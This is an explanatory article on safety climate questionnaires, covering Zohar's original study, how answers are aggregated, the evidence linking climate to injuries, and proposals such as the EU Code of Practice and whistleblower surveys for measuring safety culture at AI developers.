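# Safety climate surveys and their use at AI companies

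## What safety climate is and how Zohar first measured it

Safety climate is the shared perception among people in an organisation of how much priority safety has when it competes with other goals such as speed, output or cost. Industrial psychologists measure it with questionnaires in which employees rate statements about what their managers and colleagues do. They then average the answers into a score for a workgroup or company. The method began in factories and spread to hospitals, mines, transport and energy production. Recently, several writers have proposed similar surveys for AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

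Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist at the Technion in Israel, introduced the measure in 1980 to help explain why people in one factory may work much more carefully than people in another with the same machines, regulations and goggles. Rules alone do not determine how people behave. *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries* (Zohar, 2016) reports that in 413 high-risk workgroups, only 66 per cent of observable behaviour was safety-oriented by the companies' own rules, as were only 19 per cent of daily discussions. Both managers and workers took shortcuts under routine conditions.

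Zohar argued that workers learn what the company really wants by watching what it rewards. For example, a new metal press operator hears a safety talk on his first morning. Over the following weeks, he sees whether the foreman says anything about a missing guard, which shift gets praised, and who becomes the next foreman. If the foreman's actions contradict the talk, the operator will probably follow the foreman. Managers at the time tended to blame workers for poor safety, according to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a paper on Indonesian construction. Zohar shifted attention to what management does.

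### The definition

That paper also quotes Zohar's 1980 definition of climate as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments". "Molar" is psychologists' jargon for taking things as a whole, so molar perceptions are workers' overall impressions rather than their views of each incident. For safety in particular, Zohar wrote of perceptions of "the relative importance of safe conduct".

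In their review *Safety Climate in Organizations*, Griffin and Curcuruto (2016) call one person's impression "psychological climate" and reserve "safety climate" for impressions that members of a group share. If half the workers at a plant think safety comes first and the other half think it comes last, the average falls in the middle and describes nobody's experience. People in one workplace often form similar impressions because they see the same managers make the same decisions and talk about them with each other.

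Perceptions, in this sense, are workers' accounts of what happens around them, as distinct from their feelings about it. "The foreman stops the line when a guard is missing" is a perception, whereas "I hate working near an open press" is a feeling. Workers can use their perceptions to judge what is likely to happen if they stop to fix the guard or carry on without it.

Nearly every company and employee will agree that safety is important, so that statement alone carries little information. The word "relative" matters because it is more useful to know what safety outranks. Zohar and Luria (2005) therefore define climate by the behaviour that an organisation rewards and supports when safety competes with other operational demands.

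### The 1980 study

Zohar started from older research that had compared factories with many accidents and factories with few. He wrote seven sets of items describing the events, practices and procedures that distinguished the two groups, according to *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia. He piloted 49 items with 120 workers. The final questionnaire had 40, and workers rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale.

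The main sample was 20 industrial organisations in Israel, from metalworking, food processing, chemicals and textiles. It was a stratified sample, meaning that Zohar divided the field into categories first and drew from each. Within every plant he took another stratified random sample, of 20 production workers, which makes about 400 people in all. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose answers rise and fall together, gave him eight dimensions:

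- the importance of safety training
- management's attitudes toward safety
- the effects of safe conduct on promotion
- the effects of safe conduct on social status
- the level of risk at the workplace
- the effects of the required work pace on safety
- the status of the safety officer
- the status of the safety committee

All eight concern workers' perceptions, not their own attitudes. Even "management's attitudes" means the attitudes that workers see in their managers. Only one of the eight, the level of risk, is about physical danger. Most of the others concern standing and reward: whether careful people get promoted, whether colleagues respect them, and whether anyone listens to the safety officer.

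Zohar found that workers in the same company largely agreed with one another, and that company averages ranged from neutral to highly positive. No company averaged below neutral, which is a little odd. Perhaps these were decent factories, or perhaps workers hesitate to rate their employer badly, but we can't tell which from the scores.

The organisational researcher William Glick later calculated the consistency of the averages, which the ILO Encyclopaedia gives as 0.981, where the maximum is 1. Roughly, this means that if Zohar had questioned a different 20 workers in each factory, the new averages would have correlated with the old ones at about 0.98. Averaging over 20 people raises any such figure. The formula is R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where R is the reliability of an average, k is the number of people in it and r is the correlation between two workers from the same factory. With k =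 20 and R = 0.981, r is about 0.72, which is still very high and means that most of the variation in answers lay between factories rather than within them. A consistent average can still be wrong if, for example, everyone in a plant gives overly favourable answers out of fear of the same foreman. Averaging doesn't remove that bias, which may even make the workers appear to agree more.

As an outside check, Zohar had safety inspectors rank the factories within each industry by their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes. He compared these rankings with the order of the climate scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Factories with a better climate tended to have programmes that the inspectors judged more effective. The two dimensions that mattered most in determining a factory's climate level were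 how workers saw management's attitudes about safety and how relevant they thought safety was to the general production process. Zohar concluded that safety should be managed as part of production, by the same managers who control everything else there.

The 20 factories were spread over four industries, with about five in each, and five factories can be ranked in only 120 ways. A ranking would match the inspectors' exactly by chance once in 120 times, and would match it with at most one neighbouring pair swapped (a correlation of at least 0.9) five times in 120, or about 4 per cent. Even an excellent match within one industry is therefore modest evidence, and the case depends on similar results in several industries.

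The inspectors judged programmes and practices, and the workers were describing some of the same things from the inside, including the training, the committee and the safety officer. The correlation is good evidence that workers' reports track something a trained outsider can also see. It is much weaker evidence that a factory with a high score will have fewer injuries next year, since Zohar did not test the scores against accident counts. It also doesn't show what causes what. A good programme may improve the climate, or a management that cares about safety may produce both.

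Accident counts would have had problems too. *Towards a model of safety culture* (Cooper, 2000) points out that recorded accidents can fall because an incentive scheme discourages people from reporting them, and that a company that genuinely has no accidents has no continuing data for judging its safety. Using inspectors' judgements was reasonable for a first study, though they don't measure harm itself.

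Zohar's eight dimensions have not replicated well. When Brown and Holmes gave his questionnaire to American workers in 1986, the eight-dimension model did not fit their data, and a three-dimension model fit better. A later study of construction workers found that two dimensions were enough. Every version included perceptions of management. Beus (2019) criticizes climate measures more broadly, citing the 1980 scale among the examples. Many, Beus argues, either apply poorly beyond the people they were developed on, or omit relevant content and include irrelevant content. Zohar's "level of risk" dimension seems to be irrelevant content, because a worker can accurately report that a foundry is more dangerous than a bakery without indicating how highly its managers rank safety.

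### Culture, attitudes and psychological safety

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with climate, and researchers have often confused them.

Safety culture is the broadest term. According to Cooper, it first appeared in a 1987 report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals" that gives nuclear plant safety the attention it deserves, as an overriding priority. Griffin and Curcuruto locate culture in the underlying assumptions and values that guide behaviour, and treat climate as the surface of that culture at a given moment, the part that people can consciously report. For example, a worker can say whether the line stops when a machine guard is missing, but may be unable to describe a long-held assumption that nobody at the plant has ever put into words.

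Many "safety culture surveys" measure safety climate. Cooper objected that the questionnaire had become a surrogate for culture, at the expense of everything else the word covers, including what people do and how the company's systems work. He also doubted that an organisation necessarily has a single culture. One department may carry out a risk assessment before every job while another gets around all the rules to keep production going, and a single company-wide figure would hide that difference.

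A safety attitude is an individual's evaluative thoughts or feelings about safety. Griffin and Curcuruto give fatalism, scepticism and a sense of personal responsibility as examples. Cooper, however, describes climate as an aggregate of individuals' attitudes and perceptions, and many questionnaires mix the two. The distinction is still useful because the same person can agree that "I care about safety" while disagreeing that "this company puts safety first."

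Psychological safety is the shared belief that one can speak up in a group without punishment or humiliation. It can apply to any subject, but it matters for accidents when someone needs to report a hazard, such as a leaking valve. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* treats psychological safety as an intermediate step, in which a good safety climate makes people feel free to talk and they then raise safety problems more openly. That is plausible, and it implies that safety climate and psychological safety are distinct, since people can feel free to raise a problem even if management doesn't act on it.

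### Declared and enacted priority

A company states its priorities in policies and speeches and acts on them in its decisions, but most decisions don't show how it ranks safety. If the safe way to clean a machine is also the fastest, a manager devoted to safety and a manager who cares only about output will both order it, so workers can't tell which kind they have. The two managers will choose differently only when the safe course means losing an hour of production, missing a delivery, or making an awkward call to a customer. Workers therefore have to judge how much safety matters from those occasions, which may be few.

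This makes a good score from a quiet year hard to interpret. The National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, describes a company whose climate is positive while operations run smoothly. Then work falls behind, someone asks an employee to skip scheduled maintenance to avoid downtime, shifts get longer, and the climate weakens. The Council takes this as a sign that climate changes with circumstances, while culture is stable. Alternatively, employees may have been guessing at management's priorities in the quiet period, from speeches and easy decisions, until the backlog gave them their first real evidence. On either reading, a survey taken before the backlog would not have shown what would happen to safety when work fell behind.

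A hypothetical company helps test these distinctions. It makes a technical product that could do serious harm, and nearly all of its 300 employees worry about that. They read about the risks in their own time, and many joined to reduce them. Ten times in the past two years, the safety checks were unfinished as a launch date approached, and each time the chief executive thanked the safety team for its work and launched on schedule.

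This company's safety climate is poor even though its employees care a great deal. On an attitude questionnaire, they would give close to full marks to "I feel personally responsible for preventing harm", but on a climate questionnaire they would give very low marks to statements such as "management delays a launch when safety checks are unfinished". They would also agree closely on those low marks, because they all watched the same ten launches.

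Psychological safety at this company could well be high, since anyone may object at the staff meeting without suffering for it, even though the launch goes ahead. The culture is harder to judge. Everyone, including the newest engineer, may take it for granted that a late product will fail, in which case a new chief executive would change little. Or the habit of launching despite objections may be the current chief executive's own and would leave with him. The climate score would be the same in either case, so someone would have to interview people and watch a few decisions to find out.

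Suppose the staff of a second company find safety work tedious and say so, but its managers have held back every launch with unfinished checks, and people who hid a problem have lost their bonuses. This company has a good safety climate despite its staff's weak attitudes to safety. If Zohar is right about how workers learn what a company wants, its bored engineers should be the ones who finish the checks.

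## How answers become a climate score, and what the score predicts

### From individual answers to a group score

Most climate questionnaires are lists of statements that workers rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Each statement needs a clear referent, the person or body it is about. "Safety comes first here" is a poor statement because one worker may think of the chief executive and another of the foreman. Zohar and Luria avoided this problem by starting every statement with either top management or "my direct supervisor".

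The researcher averages each worker's ratings, and then averages those across the group. To check that the members agree closely enough for that average to count as a shared climate, researchers usually calculate an index called r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers, which measures how far they spread around their average, and σ² is the variance expected if people answered at random. On a five-point scale with every answer equally likely, σ² is 2. The index is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers are as spread out as random answers. Researchers commonly require an index of at least 0.70 before they treat the average as a climate score.

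For example, suppose two teams of five rate whether their supervisor sticks to the safety rules when work falls behind. Team A answers 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Its average is 3, s² is 0.5, and r_wg is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Team B answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its average is also 3, but s² is 2.5 and r_wg is −0.25, which researchers by convention set to 0. Only Team A has a shared climate. Team B's members may work different shifts, or the supervisor may treat them differently, and finding out which would be better than reporting the average.

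The index can overstate agreement. Zohar and Luria point out that workers tend to use only part of the scale, so random answers would spread less than the formula assumes. If random answers fell evenly on 2, 3 and 4, σ² would be 0.67 and Team A's r_wg would drop to 0.25. Longer questionnaires also make the threshold easier to pass. For J items with an average variance of s̄², the index becomes J(1 − s̄²/σ²) / [J(1 − s̄²/σ²) + s̄²/σ²]. A team whose answers vary half as much as random ones fails with 0.50 on a single item but passes with 0.94 on 16 equally scattered items. Zohar and Luria preferred to measure climate strength, meaning how closely members agree, by the standard deviation of the answers.

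### Companies and teams

Top management sets the policies, but supervisors carry them out with some discretion. If a supervisor tells his team to skip a procedure whenever production falls behind, his workers could reasonably rate top management at 4 and him at 2. A single question about "management" would not capture that difference.

Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 workgroups at 36 Israeli manufacturing plants. Workers rated 16 statements about top management, such as whether it considers safety when setting production speed, and 16 about their supervisor, such as whether the supervisor is strict about safety at the end of a shift, when everyone wants to go home. Over the next three months, a safety inspector audited the hazards at each plant, and observers visited each workgroup seven times at random to record what share of behaviour was safe.

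Company climate correlated with audit scores at 0.46, and team climate correlated with observed safe behaviour at 0.38. Squaring these correlations shows that company climate accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in audit scores, and team climate for about 14 per cent of the variation in safe behaviour. These shares are modest, but the workers took no part in conducting the audits or the observations.

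Teams in companies with a better climate worked more safely, but once Zohar and Luria took each team's own climate into account, company climate added nothing detectable to the prediction. They concluded that top management affects behaviour through supervisors. This is plausible, since a supervisor can praise or criticise someone every day, while a promotion may take years. The comparison somewhat favours the team score, because the company score is the same for every team in a plant and can't explain why some work more safely than others.

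Teams in the same company differed a lot. The standard deviation of team scores within a company averaged 0.60 points, against 0.72 for all 401 teams together, so most of the variation between teams was within companies. Of the teams whose climate score was far from their company's, 84 per cent scored higher. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter than company policy more readily than those who are laxer. Differences between teams were somewhat smaller where work was more routine (a correlation of −0.24) and where employees agreed more about top management (−0.19). With only 36 companies, though, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

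### Two questionnaires in use

*Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey that researchers from five Nordic countries developed. Three of the survey's seven dimensions are about managers: their safety priority, commitment and competence; how far they involve workers in safety; and how fairly they treat people after an accident. The other four are about the workgroup: its commitment to safety, refusal to accept risks, communication and learning, and trust in the company's safety systems.

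The 50 items cover only perceptions. Kines and colleagues treat the worker as an observer reporting on the group. They left out attitudes, partly because people may be more inclined to give a respectable answer when asked about their own. They also left out perceived risk, which depends heavily on personality. In four studies, the scores distinguished between organisational units and predicted workers' motivation, how safe they thought the workplace was, and how safely they said they behaved. Workers reported all three outcomes themselves, so this is weaker validation than Zohar and Luria's.

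The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, commissioned the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory from Alliance Manchester Business School in 2022. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) describes how the researchers interviewed staff, had people think aloud while reading draft items, and tested the questionnaire on 952 people and then on 3,480 people at 15 of the industry's 17 organisations. The inventory covers climate as well as culture. It has six dimensions and 15 sub-dimensions, and comes in versions of 60, 30 and 15 items.

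The researchers also asked ONR's inspectors to rate each organisation's safety performance. Organisations that the inspectors rated highly scored better on all six dimensions than those they rated poorly. This fits the findings with inspectors in Zohar's 1980 study. However, the sample included only 15 organisations, and the inspectors' ratings may partly reflect their impressions of each organisation's culture.

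The inventory is now an online tool. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) gives averages from the 15 organisations, against which others can compare themselves:

| Dimension | Average for each sub-dimension (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Senior leadership | Communication 3.99, consistency 3.79, openness 4.09 |
| Line management | Communication 4.16, consistency 4.42, openness 4.21 |
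| Immersion | Feeling valued 3.75, lack of disengagement 4.14 |
| Accountability | Presence of accountability 3.65, fair treatment of mistakes 3.64 |
| Challenge | Questioning attitude 4.41, sensitivity to weak signals 4.53 |
| Reporting | Feeling safe 4.00, confidence 3.64, informed compliance 4.26 |

Staff rated their line managers well above senior leaders on "consistency" (doing what they say), which is a good reason to measure the two groups separately. Staff also felt fairly safe reporting a problem but were less confident that anyone would act on the report.

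The score also depends on how the answers are averaged. Shaw gives 3.40 for senior leaders' consistency, while ONR's guide gives 3.79. The guide weights each organisation equally, whereas Shaw appears to average over all 3,480 respondents. If so, organisations with more respondents probably scored lower.

ONR advises organisations to investigate any score at least one standard deviation below the industry average, which for senior leaders' consistency means 3.50 or less. It warns against applying these benchmarks to small teams. In a team of ten with an average of 3.79, one person changing their score from 4 to 1 lowers the average to 3.49, which is below the threshold and makes the team appear to have a problem.

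### Why the scales are hard to compare

Vu and De Cieri (2015), in *A review and evaluation of safety culture and safety climate measurement tools*, found 220 publicly available questionnaires and assessed 206 of them. Only 18 met their criteria for reliability and validity.

In *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, Beus, Payne and colleagues collected 1,504 items from 62 scales. They rejected 570 (38 per cent) because the items did not fit the definition of safety climate. Some, for example, were about the respondent's own conduct or beliefs, or about how dangerous the job was. So if two companies use different scales and one scores 4.1 and the other 3.7, the scores may not show which has the better climate.

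Irrelevant items can also distort research findings. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, an earlier review of studies on injuries, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that scales with more irrelevant items showed a stronger link between climate scores and past injuries, not the weaker one they expected. One likely reason is that people who have seen colleagues hurt will agree that the job is dangerous, which lowers the climate score whatever their managers do.

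### Injuries and behaviour

Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, surveyed 53 workgroups in one manufacturing company, then used their records to count "microaccidents" over five months. These were minor injuries that resulted from behaviour and needed medical attention. Groups with poorer climate scores later had more of them. Minor injuries suit such a study because they are frequent enough to count, whereas most groups would have had no serious injury in five months.

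*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 90 studies on factors associated with safe behaviour and accidents. Workers' safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest links to safe behaviour, closely followed by climate. Group climate had the strongest link to accidents and injuries of all the factors examined, including personality and job satisfaction. However, much of the group-level evidence came from small samples, some with only 10, 17 or 21 groups or sites. Most of the 90 studies also measured cause and effect at about the same time.

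The 2010 meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues is more informative because it separates injuries before the survey from injuries after it:

| Relationship | Correlation | Results pooled | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past injuries and group climate | −0.29 | 10 | 251 groups |
| Group climate and later injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 groups |
| Past injuries and one person's perceptions | −0.16 | 32 | 16,011 people |

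The negative signs mean that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. To see roughly how strong the link is, suppose a company splits its teams into halves by climate and again by later injuries. With a correlation of −0.24, about 58 per cent of the teams with poorer climates would fall in the half with more injuries, compared with 42 per cent of the teams with better climates. Climate scores are therefore useful for predicting injuries across a hundred teams, although they are a weak guide to what will happen in any one team.

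The correlation between climate and later injuries also varied by setting, and Beus and colleagues estimated that its true value could lie between −0.65 and 0.18. The correlation was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because managers, machines and the climate itself had changed. For injuries serious enough that American employers must record them, the researchers found only two studies that measured climate before the injuries occurred. These studies covered 50 groups and gave a correlation of −0.08, but that is too little evidence to say whether climate predicts serious injuries less well than minor ones.

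The injury counts are unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline. If workers under bad managers hide more injuries, the recorded figures will make those managers look better than they are, and the true link between climate and injuries may be stronger than −0.24.

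### Cause and effect

Many studies measure safety climate and safe behaviour with a single questionnaire, so the same worker reports on both. Someone who is in a good mood or loyal to the company may rate both highly. A cross-industry study by Beus and colleagues found that climate and safe behaviour correlated at 0.80 across workgroups when both came from one survey. They attributed this partly to the shared survey and response scale, and partly to similar wording in the climate and behaviour items. Zohar and Luria used independent observers to measure behaviour and found a correlation of 0.38. The two studies differ in other ways, but a gap that large is a good reason to discount results that rest on self-reports alone.

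Another problem is that an injury can lower climate scores. Suppose a worker loses a fingertip in March, and in an April survey his colleagues rate their managers lower because of it. A researcher who compares the April scores with the past year's injuries will find that poor climate goes with injuries, even if the climate didn't cause them.

Many studies had this design, and researchers usually presented them as evidence that climate affects injuries. The 2010 meta-analysis counts them as evidence that injuries affect climate. It found a slightly stronger correlation for past injuries (−0.29) than for later ones (−0.24), but the margins of error overlap almost entirely. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke, which mixed individual and group scores, found the opposite order, with −0.22 for past injuries and −0.33 for later ones. Together, these results suggest that climate scores reflect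 past injuries about as well as they predict future ones.

Surveying people before counting injuries doesn't show what caused the injuries. If a team has worked for years with a badly designed press, last year's injuries will have lowered its climate score this spring, and the press will hurt someone again in the autumn. The score would predict that injury, but only because the press caused both. To rule this out, a researcher also needs the team's earlier injury record.

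The cross-industry study has such records for 64 workgroups in one organisation, covering the six months before the survey and the six months after. Climate correlated at −0.25 with later injuries and only −0.06 with earlier ones, which fits the idea that climate comes before injuries. For all safety incidents, which include fires, leaks and spills as well as injuries, climate correlated at −0.18 with later incidents, while earlier incidents correlated with later ones at 0.70. Past incidents were therefore a much better guide than the climate score to which workgroups would have the most incidents.

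The published correlations also allow an estimate of how much predictive value climate adds to that log. Holding earlier incidents constant shrinks the correlation between climate and later incidents from −0.18 to about −0.03, and the one between climate and later injuries from −0.25 to about −0.18. This calculation may understate climate's effect. If a team's poor climate is long-standing and also caused the earlier incidents, holding them constant removes part of that effect.

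Another approach is to see whether climate and behaviour change together. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, surveyed a packaging plant twice, 12 months apart, while employees observed their colleagues' behaviour as part of a safety programme. At each survey, departments with better scores on the main group of climate questions also behaved more safely, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.90. But changes in climate scores over the year did not closely match changes in behaviour. In the production offices and laboratory, safe behaviour rose from 78 to 96 per cent while climate scores barely moved. In the coating department, climate scores rose slightly while safe behaviour fell from 69 to 52 per cent.

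Cooper and Phillips concluded that the path from climate to behaviour to accidents is less clear than researchers had assumed, but their own evidence is limited. The size of the change in climate correlated at 0.56 with the size of the change in behaviour. This is not statistically significant, but with only six departments, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to reach significance. Employees had replaced behaviours on the checklists once everyone was performing them safely, so the later percentages partly measure different and perhaps harder behaviours. Only 35 per cent of staff answered the second survey, down from 69 per cent for the first, so some of the change in climate scores may reflect who replied.

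A stronger test would be to improve the climate in some teams, leave others alone, and compare their injuries afterwards. Zohar and Luria published a partial version of this test in 2003. According to Cooper and Phillips, they found that workers' behaviour and climate scores both changed with how supervisors dealt with their teams about safety, but did not test whether the teams whose climate improved most also improved most in behaviour.

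## Proposals to survey staff at AI developers

No AI developer seems to have published results from a validated safety climate questionnaire. European regulation includes a weak version of the idea of surveying AI developers' staff. Researchers and campaigners have proposed stronger versions, and one nonprofit has launched its own survey. Most of these efforts focus on whether people can raise concerns, which is only part of what determines how safely a company works.

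### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, security or society as a whole. The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 that offers these companies one way to comply. Under Measure 8.3 of its safety chapter, they promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give seven examples of indicators that a company has one. The fourth concerns anonymous staff surveys, which should show three things:

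- employees feel able to speak up about systemic risks
- they know which channels they can use
- they understand the company's Framework, the document that sets out how it manages these risks

The company would decide almost everything else about the survey, including who runs it, how often, and whether contractors take part. There is also no pass mark. If 70 per cent of staff felt comfortable raising concerns, the company could call that a good result, and a critic could reply that nearly a third of staff would hesitate to report a danger.

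A company can also comply without surveying anyone. The code is voluntary, and companies may meet their legal obligations in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Even for companies that sign, the survey is one example in a list joined by "and/or". Good survey results wouldn't prove compliance either. A company that meets every condition listed in Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for managing risk, is presumed to comply, but Measure 8.3 has no equivalent provision.

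Survey results would probably stay inside the company. The code's signatories must keep records of how they assess and reduce systemic risk, and show them on request to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models. The code counts measures on risk culture as part of reducing risk, so the AI Office could reasonably ask about a survey. The Commission has had the power to enforce such requests since 2 August 2026. But the code's publication rules cover only summaries of the Framework and of the reports on each model, so the public and the staff surveyed might never see the results.

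*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Many of the 28 are small firms that the safety chapter is unlikely to affect. The chapter's drafters say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations on systemic risk.

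There is little sign that any signatory runs the kind of survey Measure 8.3 describes. Companies' Frameworks might be expected to mention such surveys, since METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes promoting a healthy risk culture in its outline of what a Framework should cover. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents, describes xAI's as the only one that mentions employee surveys, and those surveys are about something else. Companies may survey their staff without announcing it.

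### Assessment by outsiders

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a more demanding system, in which regulators would set the highest acceptable probability for each type of catastrophe and a company would have to show that its risk stays below that limit. The paper's illustrative limit for AI systems escaping human control is 1 in 100,000. Most of the evidence would be technical, such as tests of how a model behaves, but some would concern the company itself, including its safety culture.

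One proposal takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. It describes teams of international experts who visit a nuclear facility, watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the facility's past decisions. The experts look at subjects including leaders' commitment to safety, the systems for reporting risks and the resources that safety receives. An AI developer could similarly be required to give regulators evidence of its safety culture, or to get a high enough score from independent assessors.

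The main advantage of this approach is that assessors can check what staff say against what happened. If staff report that managers always wait for the safety tests, assessors can check whether they did so for the last ten launches. However, Wasil and colleagues don't say which questions to ask, what score would be high enough, or how a score for culture would help to show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. The agency manual they cite for details is a guide for organisations assessing their own culture, so someone would have to adapt it for outside assessors.

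*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to a company's confidential information, including governance records and interviews with staff. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". That is a fair objection to Measure 8.3, which allows a company to write, run and interpret its own survey.

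The auditors would assess safety culture in depth from time to time, on the grounds that it changes slowly. They would continuously monitor things that change faster, such as a model's behaviour, and do extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. This schedule makes sense for deep assumptions and habits, but climate can change faster, as in the National Safety Council's example of a company whose climate weakened once work fell behind. A survey done before a rushed launch would miss whatever staff learned from the launch. A short climate survey would therefore be more useful in the reviews that follow a release.

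### Publishing the answers

A simpler idea, raised in online discussion of how to rate AI companies, is for companies to survey employees anonymously about their attitudes to safety and publish the results, which would help outsiders follow a company over time. But employees' attitudes do not show what the company does, since its chief executive can launch every model on schedule even if employees constantly worry about catastrophe.

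In its open call *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Level 1) and evidence of how well those policies work (Level 2). Level 2 evidence includes the number of reports, the share of whistleblowers who later left the company, and how well staff know and understand the system and how much they trust it. A company could measure staff knowledge, understanding and trust through anonymous surveys.

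These surveys would cover mostly the same topics as those in Measure 8.3, but the results would be public. AIWI argues in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the post that launched the campaign, that this should create no major workload, because companies that take whistleblowing seriously should already collect the data.

AIWI checked OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and none had reached Level 2. The Level 1 result may be out of date, since Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was planning to release its policy. A published policy would still not show outsiders whether Anthropic's staff trust it.

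### Surveys that bypass the companies

In an earlier anonymous survey of staff by AIWI, one person said they were not well informed about their company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

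AIWI presents these as individual comments, without counts, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. But they suggest that the survey in Measure 8.3 could be hard to interpret. If people are afraid to ask how to report a concern, few of them will know the channels. A company that found low awareness might send a reminder email, which would not address the fear that caused it.

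AIWI's newer survey, which it developed with Coventry University, is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover four subjects:

- awareness of concerns that people could raise
- barriers to speaking up
- how concerns are evaluated
- channels for disclosure

Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. The university's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI says it does not record IP addresses.

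Anonymity makes it hard to know who is answering. To screen out outsiders, AIWI recruits through particular routes, which give a first indication of where respondents work, and includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. It also removes contradictory responses and monitors metadata for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. Yet on the web page that describes this monitoring, AIWI also promises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could reasonably want that clarified before answering.

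AIWI does not compare or rank companies, and it tells respondents that favorable or unfavorable answers will neither help nor hurt their employer. This removes one reason to slant answers, but it also loses some of the most useful information. Safety climate is a property of a group, so a climate score requires knowing each respondent's company and preferably their team. If 120 respondents named their employer and were spread evenly over the six companies, there would be 20 from each. Zohar questioned the same number per factory, but he selected workers at random, while AIWI's respondents choose to take part.

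The survey is therefore better suited to finding out what stops people across the industry from speaking up than to measuring the climate at any one company. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public as of early December 2026.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a commercial survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54 per cent, it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing shares in the company.

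These figures are weak evidence about AI developers. "AI workers" could include people at firms that only build products on another company's model. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a person who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim would count among the 82 per cent. The figure also includes anyone who has ever stayed silent, so it could be high even at a company where people usually speak up.

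### Surveys on other subjects

In its framework, xAI says it will survey employees to forecast important developments in AI, such as gains in capabilities and benchmark results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives xAI 50 per cent for risk culture and mentions the survey as a strength.

That seems generous, since an engineer can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately without knowing whether managers would delay a release. Forecasts can still help with safety, because a company that expects a jump in capabilities has time to prepare. xAI's survey fits better under a separate provision of the EU code, under which companies must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they already have, and may use surveys to do so.

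The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index, sends companies a questionnaire to answer about their own policies. This is a reasonable way to learn whether a company has an anonymous reporting channel, but learning whether engineers would dare to use it requires asking the engineers.

### Asking whether safety wins against a deadline

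Zohar's concept of climate is about how safety ranks against other goals, which none of the three findings in Measure 8.3 addresses. Comfort in raising concerns is close to psychological safety, and awareness of the channels and understanding of the Framework are forms of knowledge.

Reporting and safety knowledge are both worth measuring. A company can hardly fix a problem that nobody reports, and Christian and colleagues found that safety knowledge was among the factors most strongly linked to safe behaviour. A short quiz on the Framework would be better than asking staff whether they understand it, because someone who has misread a rule will still say yes.

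A company could do well on all three findings in Measure 8.3 and still give safety a low priority, if it launches on schedule regardless of what its engineers report. ONR's figures for the British nuclear industry show a milder problem, with staff feeling fairly safe reporting a problem but less confident in the response. A survey limited to the three findings would miss this lower confidence.

Two other indicators in Measure 8.3 come closer to Zohar's concept: that incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and that the company acts appropriately on internal reports. The code does not suggest asking staff about either, though a company could easily add questions on both to its survey.

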